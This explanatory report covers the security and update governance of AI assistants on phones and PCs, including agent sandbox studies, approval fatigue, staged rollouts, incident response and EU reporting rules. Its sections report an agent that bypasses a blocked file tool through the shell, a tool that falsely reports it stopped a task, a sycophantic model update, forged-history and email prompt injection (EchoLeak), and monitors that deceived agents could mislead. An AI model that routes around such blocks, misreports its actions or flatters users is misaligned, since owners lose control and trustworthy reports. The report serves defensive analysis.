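Li and colleagues studied three coding tools that programmers run on their own computers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for the equivalent of each in agents. They found 11 working and 65 missing. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent could bypass. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning about security didn't apply.

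The total count is less informative than the individual experiments, and it makes the situation look worse, or at least less clear, than it is. It gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing audit log, and most of the verdicts come from reading documentation. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms on the running tools and changed two verdicts, both from "missing" to "present but weak".

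In one of them, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in a mode that skips approval prompts. The model could still write there through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. It did so in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody had attacked the model; it was trying to complete its task.

Stopping an agent was unreliable too. In all five runs, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running. Codex CLI did stop its task, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. Phone owners would want to know which of these happens when they press "stop" on their assistant.

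The tools also relied too much on their own records. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved conversation and reopened it, all three tools treated the entry as something the user had typed. An attacker would first need access to the user's files, but someone who had gained access once could use forged entries to keep giving the tools instructions.

### From developer tools to phones

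Neither study tested Gemini on Android, Siri AI or Copilot, and some of the findings don't apply to them. A phone assistant normally has no shell. It also doesn't install add-ons from an open marketplace, which several of the attacks on OpenClaw relied on. Leaks of one person's conversations to another are mainly a problem when several people can message the same agent, so they matter more on a shared device than on a phone with one owner.

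Other findings carry over better. The attack that made all four agents message strangers resembles the calendar attacks on Gemini. Android's two routes may have a gap similar to the one between Gemini CLI's file tool and its shell. A banking app's developer can leave transfers out of App Functions, but that protects little if the assistant can still open the app and press "transfer" on the screen. Whether it can do so on a given phone depends on which apps Google lets it operate. A limit therefore has to apply to the action itself, whichever route the assistant takes.

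Platform owners are in a better position to limit what an assistant does than OpenClaw's developers are, because they control the operating system. Google can make Android block an action regardless of what Gemini requests, while the developer of a separate agent has to work with whatever controls the operating system provides. The platform owner also decides when its own assistant is exempt from these limits.

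### Asking the user first

Most of these systems fall back on asking the owner to confirm an action, with a question such as "Send this?" The owner knows what they wanted, so they should be well placed to judge, but people get used to saying yes. Pirch and colleagues call this approval fatigue and warn that malicious add-ons can exploit it.

The most closely related figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful person approves 99.9% of them, and a person who never reads them approves 100%.

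In 2012 Felt and colleagues studied Android's old permission screens, which people saw before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android now asks for many permissions when an app needs them, which gives people more context, but an assistant that asks several times a day could lead people to ignore the requests again.

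People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption but less than a quarter of malware warnings, and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a tenth of malware warnings. The warnings' designs and the users differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. The results do show that a warning can work, and they are consistent with the idea that rare and serious warnings work best.

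That suggests asking the owner less often. If the operating system already confines an agent to one folder, it needn't ask about each file there. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. The remaining prompts could cover actions the owner can't undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. Li and colleagues point out that agents have no general way to reverse a half-finished task, and a sent email can't be taken back anyway. The prompt should also show the recipient and text directly from the message, because a model that has been tricked might misdescribe them.

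Some developers use a second AI model, which doesn't get tired, for part of this job. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. When the monitor's model crashed or returned nonsense, both tools blocked the action, as they should. The monitors also allowed 44 of 45 harmless actions. The experiment didn't include attempts to trick them into approving a harmful action. That is the harder test, because both monitors read text that the agent had written, and an agent that had been fooled might pass the deception on to them.

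### Teaching the model to give up

A model that accepted a refusal would cause fewer of these problems. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, includes this requirement for the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to the trade publication THE Journal. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

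Under such a code, a model blocked by the file tool would report that it couldn't finish, and wouldn't try the shell instead. This behavior is worth training for because no list of permissions can anticipate every workaround. The code also covers cases that containment handles badly, where the agent's permissions allow an action that the owner plainly didn't want.

It still doesn't meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, because it depends on the model's behavior. There is no evidence yet of how well it works. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

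## What happens when an update changes the assistant?

A security test covers one version of an assistant. RSAC's results for Apple's on-device model, for example, were out of date once Apple strengthened its protections. Updates can also make a well-tested assistant worse, sometimes with no sign on the device that anything has changed.

### Five parts that change at different speeds

An assistant has several parts, and the platform owner can change each of them separately.

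| Part | What it affects | How a change arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Which apps and data the assistant can reach | A system update, usually with a restart |
| On-device model | Summaries, suggested replies and other work done locally | A download, either with a system update or separately |
| Server model | Answers to harder requests | The company replaces the model on its own computers |
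| System instructions | Tone, refusals and when to use a tool | The company edits the text that it puts before every request |
| Settings | Which features are on and what they can read | The user, an administrator or the company changes them |

Changing one part of an assistant can cause problems in another. A new model may respond differently to the old system instructions, and a new permission may give an old model access to data it was never tested with. The version number in a phone's settings menu identifies the operating system, but perhaps not the assistant's model, instructions or permissions.

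The iOS version may not identify the on-device model. According to *Foundation Model Variation*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, the most powerful devices running iOS 27 were due to get a model called AFM 3 Core Advanced, and all others were due to get AFM 3 Core. Two people with the same version of iOS could therefore get different answers to the same question.

### What the companies tell people

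Apple ties its on-device model to the operating system, so the model changes only when the owner installs a system update. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new models in iOS 26.4 and iOS 27, and both times Apple told app developers to test their prompts again. According to the notes for 26.4, Apple also changed the safety filters to block harmless content less often.

Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to prepare for a model change by recording the old model's answers and comparing them with the new model's. They have limited time to do this, because Apple provides the older model only through its beta program. Ordinary iPhone owners can see that iOS has a new version, but they have no practical way to make the same comparison.

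Apple can change the models on its servers without updating the phone. Its public log of Private Cloud Compute software gives outsiders some evidence that a server has changed, but they can't tell from a log entry how Siri's answers will differ.

On Android, the on-device model can change without a system update. AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano, downloads new versions in the background, and the main sign an owner might notice is a temporary loss of storage space. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the phone keeps both the old and new models for up to three days, so it can switch back at once if the new one runs into an error. But the list of system packages that can connect to AICore can change only in a full Android update, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*.

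Google announces changes to Gemini's server models on a public page, *Release Notes*. The page records that Gemini 3 Flash became the default model in the Gemini app on 17 December 2025, and describes it as a major upgrade. Each entry has a "What" and a "Why", which mostly describe improvements. The entries from September 2025 to July 2026 cover models and features but mention no changes to the system instructions.

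Microsoft often updates the on-device models in Windows. Its *AI components release information* lists new versions of Phi Silica, a small language model for Copilot+ PCs, in April, May and June 2025. A typical notice, *KB5090933* (2026), states that a new version will install automatically and explains where to find it in the update history. The notice describes Phi Silica at some length but doesn't explain how the update changed the model's behavior.

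An investigator could still use the list of versions to work out which model a PC had on a given day. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) welcomed a similar page in January because the models had been arriving "quietly" and were hard to track. Owners can't do much with the information, though. Notebookcheck counted nine AI components on Copilot+ PCs, of which people could remove only one, Image Creation. The update that made it removable also installed new versions of four others.

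Administrators get release notes for Copilot's server models. *Weekly summary* (2025), a digest of Microsoft's notices, reproduces the December 2025 entry announcing GPT-5 as the default in Copilot Chat, the workplace chatbot. Microsoft promised "faster, smarter results". An administrator whose staff relied on the old model would have had to find out for themselves what GPT-5 did worse.

### Staged rollout

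In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small share of devices first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft calls its Windows version Controlled Feature Rollout. Patch My PC's *How Controlled Feature Rollout actually works* explains that an update can install a feature that is switched off, which Microsoft then turns on remotely for some devices. The feature may therefore appear weeks after the update.

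The first devices to get an update serve as its test group. Microsoft's *Delivering continuous innovation in Windows 11* describes starting with PCs whose owners install an optional monthly preview. These owners are probably more willing than most to report a problem, but they may also use their computers differently. App developers on Google's store get a random sample of users instead, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. Users in the sample get no notice that they have the new version, so they have no particular reason to watch for odd behavior.

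Staged rollout works very well for catching crashes. A phone can detect that an app has crashed and send a report with the version number, and the developer can compare crash rates before and after the update without anyone having to understand what went wrong. But when an assistant gives bad advice, the phone detects only a request that completed normally. The user has to realize the advice was bad, which is hard for someone who asked because they didn't know the answer, and then take the trouble to report it.

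Suppose an update causes an assistant to give dangerous medical advice once in every 10 million uses, and the company tests the update on 100,000 uses before releasing it. The expected number of cases in the test is 0.01, so there is about a 99% chance that the testers see no cases.

The company then sends the update to 10 million devices. If people use the assistant five times a day, that makes 50 million uses and about 5 dangerous answers a day. But if users report only 1% of them, the company receives about one report every 20 days, and in that time about 100 people receive a dangerous answer. The same fault on a billion devices would produce 500 dangerous answers a day.

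A real company would rarely wait 20 days for one complaint, and might not recognize its importance. With these numbers, the chance of receiving no report in the first three days is about 86%, so Android's three-day fallback for Gemini Nano would probably expire before the first report arrived. Google describes the fallback as protection against updates that fail with an error, so this is not a criticism of it.

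A larger first stage would produce reports sooner, but only by exposing more people to the fault. Better testing could help more. The 100,000 test uses in the example are a random sample of everything people ask, and most of them have nothing to do with medicine. If the fault appeared only when someone asked about mixing two common drugs, testers might find it in an afternoon, provided they thought to ask about drug combinations.

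### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The fault wasn't rare, but the company's usual tests missed it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about how that happened.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal could reward agreement. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

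Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and launched the model.

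The A/B test is the most worrying part of this because it resembles the first stage of a staged rollout, and the fault made its results look better. With a larger test group, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it edited the system instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's announcement on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and paid users would follow. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

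The repair was fast, but the updated model flattered people for most of a long weekend. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behavior raised concerns about mental health. It did not estimate how many people this had harmed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish known limitations along with improvements. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and one lesson it drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so they are better evidence of what it thought had gone wrong than of what it later did.

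The lesson also applies to built-in assistants, although the ChatGPT update changed a chatbot and didn't involve an operating system. Built-in assistants also use language models that a company can replace on its servers for everyone at once, and their makers are also tempted to treat satisfied users as proof of a good update. The consequences could be worse, too. A flattering chatbot might tell an angry employee that their resignation letter is brave, while an assistant with access to the mail app could also send it.

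Actions leave more evidence than advice. If an update made an assistant send messages to the wrong people, some recipients would complain, and the platform owner might see a jump in canceled or corrected actions. The hardest faults to detect would be those users approve of at the time, as with the letter.

### Updates that add, remove or switch on AI

An update can also remove the assistant. Microsoft's monthly Windows security updates, released on 11 March 2025, removed the Copilot app from some PCs. Microsoft's *March 11, 2025—KB5053598 (OS Build 26100.3476)* (2025) describes the app as "unintentionally uninstalled and unpinned from the taskbar". Microsoft had issued a fix by 20 March, according to Windows Latest's *Copilot app for Windows 11 fixed* (2025).

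The accidental removal of Copilot did little harm, since anyone who missed it could get it back from Microsoft's app store. But it shows that a security update, which people have good reason to install, can unintentionally change the assistant on their PC. A similar mistake could turn on a feature that someone had refused. Microsoft said it was returning affected devices to their original state. To do that properly, it had to distinguish people who had lost Copilot to the bug from people who had removed it on purpose.

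Apple deliberately turned its AI on by default. People who updated to iOS 18.1 or 18.2 saw a prompt asking whether they wanted Apple Intelligence. From iOS 18.3, in early 2025, setup enabled it automatically for new users and people upgrading, and 9to5Mac reported that the iPad and Mac would follow. MacStories' *iOS and iPadOS 18.3 Tweak Apple Intelligence and Add a Few Features* called this the biggest change in the release and "largely hidden from view". The features themselves changed little, but people no longer had to agree before they were turned on.

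Microsoft planned something similar for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, its workplace assistant. In September 2025 it told administrators that the app would install itself on Windows devices that had Microsoft's Office apps. Windows Central's *Temporary setback for Microsoft 365 Copilot app plans* reported that the company had put off the December rollout. Microsoft rescheduled it for mid-June to mid-July 2026. In its notice (Microsoft, 2025), the company let administrators opt out, advised them to tell their users beforehand, and excluded customers in the European Economic Area.

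An update can change what a setting does without changing the user's choice. In July 2025, Google altered Gemini so that turning off its activity setting no longer blocked its connections to other apps. Engadget's *What do Google's Gemini privacy changes actually mean?* judged the new arrangement better for privacy, but users who never read Google's email wouldn't have known that turning the setting off now did less.

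An update can also move stored data. When Microsoft began merging its Copilot apps in August 2026, it retired some features, including Group Chat and Podcasts, and moved files from the standalone app to OneDrive, its online storage service, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess*. Microsoft told users that their chat history and most of their content would move with them. Most people would want that, but anyone who had worked out where Copilot kept their files would have to work it out again.

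Companies and schools get more protection from unexpected changes than households do. Microsoft's *Temporary enterprise feature control* explains that some new features stay off on PCs whose updates an organization manages, to give it time to prepare. These included Copilot in Windows in September 2023 and Click to Do, which offers AI actions for whatever is on the screen, in April 2025. The delay is sensible because a confusing change can disrupt thousands of workers at once, but it means people at home, who have no IT department to ask, get such features first.

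### Fast updates and slow ones

The best argument for fast updates is that they also deliver repairs, such as Microsoft's server-side fix for EchoLeak and OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's instructions. Apple's fix for the RSAC attack took months, although it isn't clear how much of that time Apple spent finding a fix and how much it spent waiting for an iOS release.

Slow updates give people outside the company time to examine a new model. Apple ties its on-device model to iOS, so developers can try the new model in a beta and researchers can say which version they tested, whereas a server model can change in the middle of a study. But Chawake (2026), in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, warns that Apple's release cycle could leave Siri behind. Competition will probably push Apple to update faster, whether or not the changes are safer.

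Staging also delays features and fixes. Windows Latest complained in *Microsoft promises more control over Windows 11 feature rollouts* (2026) that most users waited about six months for a new Start menu that Microsoft had already announced. More seriously, Microsoft also stages some critical bug fixes, so a fully updated PC can still have a bug that Microsoft has already fixed for others. Users can't see where they are in the queue. Microsoft has promised them more control over which features they get.

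How quickly a company releases an update should depend on what the update changes. A fix that removes some of the assistant's access, or makes it ask before sending something, can usually go out quickly, because the worst likely result is an annoyed user. A change that gives the assistant more data, lets it do more without asking, or replaces the default model should have a longer first stage and a notice that people can understand. Some updates reduce one risk but increase another. For example, a new model may resist prompt injection better but be more sycophantic, and the company then has to decide which problem is more urgent.

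System instructions are a difficult case because they are easy to edit. Apple recommends that app developers consider keeping prompts on a server, partly so that they can try a new one on a few people and quickly undo it if something is wrong. But a company can also change how an assistant behaves for everyone in a few minutes, without the testing that a new model would get. A rushed edit to fix one fault could easily introduce another.

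### Governance drift

To measure whether a company is keeping track of all this, Chung and Badhe propose a score for governance drift, the last of their six privacy failures:

governance drift = material changes that nobody reviewed ÷ all material changes

A change is "material" if it could alter an audit finding, such as what the assistant can read, how long it keeps data or where it sends it. The change might be to the model, the operating system, a policy, a tool or the user interface. It counts as reviewed if the company compares the old and new versions, repeats the earlier tests or records a decision to make an exception. The score is the share of material changes that were not reviewed, so a company that made 20 in a year and reviewed 15 would score 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A lower score is better, but even one unreviewed change counts as a failure.

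Chung and Badhe also describe how an organization with many devices could look for drift. It would run the same task under the same policy on the old and new versions, then list every recipient that got data only from the new one. For each recipient, it would check whether users got a notice and whether anyone had reviewed the change. Devices that sent back no data would count as missing, because a lack of data doesn't show that they are safe.

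This would have been useful in several of the cases above. Repeating a simple test after July 2025, such as asking Gemini to send a WhatsApp message with activity turned off, would have shown that the setting's effect had changed. But Chung and Badhe define the measure without calculating it for any product, so nobody can yet use it to compare Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Outsiders would find this fraction difficult to calculate because the denominator is the number of all material changes, and only the company knows how many it makes to server models and system instructions. A company could also improve its score by classifying fewer changes as material. And if a new menu label counts as material, the fraction gives it the same weight as permission to send email.

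A good score could also be misleading. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update before releasing it, with automated tests, expert testers and a trial on real users, but it didn't test for flattery. It could still have recorded the change as reviewed, with no governance drift, because the measure counts whether a review took place.

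## How are faults stopped across millions of devices?

Some faults will reach people's devices however carefully a company reviews its updates. A response usually has six stages: detecting the fault, confirming it, containing the damage, repairing the cause, notifying the people affected and reviewing what went wrong. Containing the damage may just mean switching a feature off before anyone knows the cause. Software companies have long experience with these stages, but AI assistants make most of them harder.

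### What is harder with an assistant

An assistant that texts the wrong sister doesn't trigger a crash report, so the company may have to rely on complaints, which can be hard to interpret. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for six weeks that its work had got worse, but they described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes this to three unrelated changes, each of which reached a different group of users on a different schedule. The underlying model hadn't changed, so testing it alone would not have revealed the cause. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had fixed all three by 20 April.

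Engineers usually confirm a fault by making it happen again. This is harder with language models because they normally generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. If an assistant makes a mistake on a request once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an engineer who tries that request 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance.

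Even that assumes the engineer has the same request, the same model and the mailbox as it was at the time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, warns that the text that misled an agent may be gone after the incident. It recommends recording every step that led to the harm. For an assistant that sent a bad message, that would include what it had read beforehand.

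*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters, so that investigators can work out which one failed. For the flight request, the log would contain the mailbox search, the airline's email and the message to the sister. Such logs would also record users' private lives in detail. Apple promises to delete requests to Private Cloud Compute, and Google makes a similar promise for AICore. These policies protect users' privacy but also remove evidence that investigators could use.

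Anthropic ran into this conflict in 2025, while investigating three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. In an explanation that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company said that its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback.

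A company could ask a user to share one failed conversation, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that incident reports could use redacted logs. These are sensible compromises for faults that users notice, but they do little about an attack like EchoLeak, where the victim would have seen a normal answer and had no reason to report it. A company without logs also can't tell which users were affected, so it has to warn everyone or no one.

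### EchoLeak: a quick fix that took months

EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider's email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, was on Microsoft's servers, so one repair covered every customer, but working out what to change took months. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Adir Gruss, a cofounder of the company behind Aim Labs, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months in all, which was very long for a flaw of this kind. He said this was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

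Microsoft might have contained the flaw sooner by stopping Copilot from using email from outside the customer's organization. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict such email in certain contexts, though this excludes some relevant information. Imposing that limit on all customers in January would have annoyed them, but it would probably have blocked the attack while engineers looked for a better fix.

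Outsiders can learn little about a repair that a company makes on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public record for EchoLeak, has a dash in place of the affected version number, so an employer can't use it to work out when its staff were using the vulnerable version. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw that the company had already fixed, and says the company published the record only for transparency. The record is still useful, because without it customers might never learn that the flaw had existed.

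### Apple's false headlines

Apple had the opposite problem. Its fault was easy to see, but the remedy had to reach each phone separately.

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, its notification summaries condensed several BBC alerts into one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of the US health insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The summary made it appear that the BBC had published the claim, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. An unknown number of people received it, according to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*.

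Apple's software also shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested", as Willison mentioned when commenting on the BBC's complaint. The following week Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline*. Before the final of the world darts championship had started, another alert falsely reported that Luke Littler had won it.

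In mid-January Apple agreed to suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps, but the change would only arrive with its next software update, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). That update, iOS 18.3, came out on 27 January, about six weeks after the BBC's complaint. Until an owner installed it, their phone could keep summarizing the news. Owners could also turn the summaries off, but someone who believed a false headline had no reason to do so.

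As Willison understood it, a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple had no server model to correct. Apple could still have built in a switch that phones check regularly, as Microsoft does to turn on Windows features remotely.

The fault was unusually easy to confirm because the original headlines were public and the BBC had strong reason to complain. If the same software had garbled a private text, only the recipient could have compared the summary with the original. The suspension didn't cover summaries of private messages, where mistakes were much less likely to become news.

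Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* quotes Apple's promise to improve the news summaries and bring them back in a future update. They returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. People could choose which kinds of app to summarize, and the news option carried a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning. The warning is accurate, but readers still have to check the headlines themselves.

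### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes and ten days

In July 2024, a bad update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software reached millions of computers. It is the best recent example of such a failure, though it did not involve AI assistants. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole machine.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a small file to help Falcon detect new kinds of attack. The file contained an error that CrowdStrike missed because of a bug in its checking program. The file went live at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows devices by Microsoft's count, but the affected devices included some at hospitals and airlines.

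Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Computers that already had it crashed at every start, before they could download a corrected version. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and many machines first needed a recovery key to unlock the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash.

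CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. These safeguards might have limited the damage, but they didn't apply to these small files, which were meant to go out quickly. The company trusted its checks because four earlier files of the same type had worked as expected. After the failure, it promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them.

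It is similarly tempting to treat a change to an assistant's system instructions as minor, because the text is short. Unlike CrowdStrike's fault, a bad instruction would usually leave the phone online and able to receive a correction. A faulty operating system update is more dangerous if it stops the device from starting. Windows 11 has since gained "quick machine recovery", which lets a PC that can't start connect to the internet from a separate recovery system and download a fix.

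### An hour or several months

The method of repair can greatly affect total exposure to a fault. Suppose a faulty assistant feature is on 500 million devices, and one device-day of exposure means one device having the fault for one day. If the company switches the feature off on its servers after one hour, the total is 500 million ÷ 24, or about 21 million device-days.

Now suppose the company can only fix the fault with an update to each device. The update is available at once and reaches half of the remaining devices every 10 days. After 10 days, 250 million devices still have the fault, and after 60 days about 8 million do. The total exposure is:

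500 million × 10 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 7.2 billion device-days

The ln 2 here, about 0.69, comes from adding up a quantity that keeps halving. The total is nearly 350 times the total with the server switch.

Most of this advantage disappears if the company is slow to notice the fault. Suppose detection takes 20 days, which adds 10 billion device-days with either method. The totals are then about 10 billion with the switch and 17.2 billion with the update, so the switch reduces exposure by less than half. Better detection may therefore reduce harm from faults like flattery more than a faster switch would.

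Device-days also measure exposure to a fault rather than the harm it causes. A faulty assistant could send thousands of people's private messages to the wrong recipients within an hour, while a fault that occasionally misspells a name could last a year without hurting anyone.

### What the switch costs

Turning off an assistant can hurt the people who depend on it. For example, a blind person could be using it to book a medical appointment when the company switches it off. The screen readers built into iPhones and Android phones don't need the assistant, so the phone would still work, but some apps might become unusable for that person.

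Narrower switches that turn off single functions would help. If attackers had found a way to send data out, the company could block the assistant from sending anything while still letting it describe the screen. Engineers would have to build and test these switches before an emergency, because in the first hour they can only use the ones they already have.

A switch that works on hundreds of millions of devices is also a tempting target. An attacker who gained control of it could disable an assistant or turn a dangerous feature back on. A government could order the company to switch the assistant off during protests. The company could also cite safety when it wanted to drop a feature for business reasons. This conflict of interest is more obvious when a platform owner can suspend a rival's assistant, as Google can in some circumstances.

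Platform owners could make misuse of the switch easier to spot by publishing each use with a reason and an end date. They could do this after the emergency to avoid slowing their response, though they might have to withhold some details until they had fixed the flaw.

### Comparing devices without collecting messages

A company also has to find out which devices have a fault, ideally without reading what is on them. For their comparison of old and new versions, Chung and Badhe propose a small event record. It leaves out messages, screenshots and anything the assistant has inferred, and contains four kinds of information:

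- The group the device belongs to, defined by region, policy version, type of task and the test it is running.
- The build, which identifies the version of the operating system or model.
- The event, such as a notice to the user or a transfer of data, with a code that stands for the recipient.
- Whether the system observed the event, missed it or never tried to collect it.

A program would compute the recipient's code from the recipient's identifier and a secret key. Analysts could see that 10,000 devices had contacted the same recipient without seeing which one. The key would normally change with each comparison period, which would make it hard to follow a recipient over time. But whoever holds the key could compute the code for a particular address and search the records for it.

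Small groups are a privacy risk too. If only two people in a region have a certain build, a record about their group is almost a record about them. Chung and Badhe would therefore leave groups below a minimum size out of the reports. This protects the people in those groups but could hide a fault that affects an unusual device.

The method should work well when a new build starts sending data to a new recipient, because the company could switch off the feature on that build while it investigated.

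Chung and Badhe's method would probably have missed both of the AI faults described above. Apple's false headlines didn't involve a new recipient. EchoLeak didn't depend on an update, so the old and new builds would have looked alike, and the data left through one of Microsoft's own services. No one has shown that the method works in practice, either. Chung and Badhe collected no events from real devices, and they say they haven't measured how well it detects faults or how much processing it needs.

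### What companies have to report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems in hardware and software, including operating systems. The duty also covers products that were already on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

A manufacturer must report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a "severe incident" that affects a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

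*Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Reporting near misses and unexploited flaws is voluntary. If an attack on an assistant leaves few traces, or the company has promised to delete them, the evidence that would trigger the duty to report may never turn up.

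The EU's AI Act has its own rules on "serious incidents". OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what the draft guidance covers: deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. But Article 73, the main reporting rule, applies only to high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A general phone assistant probably isn't one, because that category mostly covers particular uses, such as hiring and education, and the safety parts of regulated products.

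The timetable is confusing because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and their main requirements, but not Article 73 itself. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to some AI in regulated products, even though the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until 2028. The Commission had not published its final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the changes in summer 2026.

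Another AI Act duty, in force since August 2025, is more relevant to assistants. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to do so "without undue delay". The duty could apply to a large server model behind an assistant, but probably not to the small models that run on phones.

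Under the July 2026 regulation, the AI Office can also order a company to keep data for an investigation if the company's AI system runs on its own general-purpose model. This could keep logs from going missing, but only if the order arrives before the company deletes them.

| Assistant failure | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use planted messages to steal data from phones | Report required once there is reliable evidence | Only if the result is a serious incident and the model or system is covered |
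| Researchers find such a flaw, but there is no evidence of an attack | Voluntary | No duty |
| A summary misreports the news | No duty | No duty, unless it leads to a serious incident involving a covered model or system |
| The assistant flatters people or gives bad advice | No duty | Same as for a false summary |

Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak under either law, because it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act might also not have applied, because EchoLeak was a flaw in a cloud service and the act covers online services mainly when a product depends on them to work. Apple would probably not have had to report its false headlines either, however many people saw them.

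Other laws can fill part of the gap. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. But a breach means that personal data has been lost, altered or exposed, which may not happen when an assistant produces a false headline or a flattering answer. Regulators still depend on someone like the BBC to complain about most faults of that kind.

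## What must Google and Apple open to rival assistants in the European Union?

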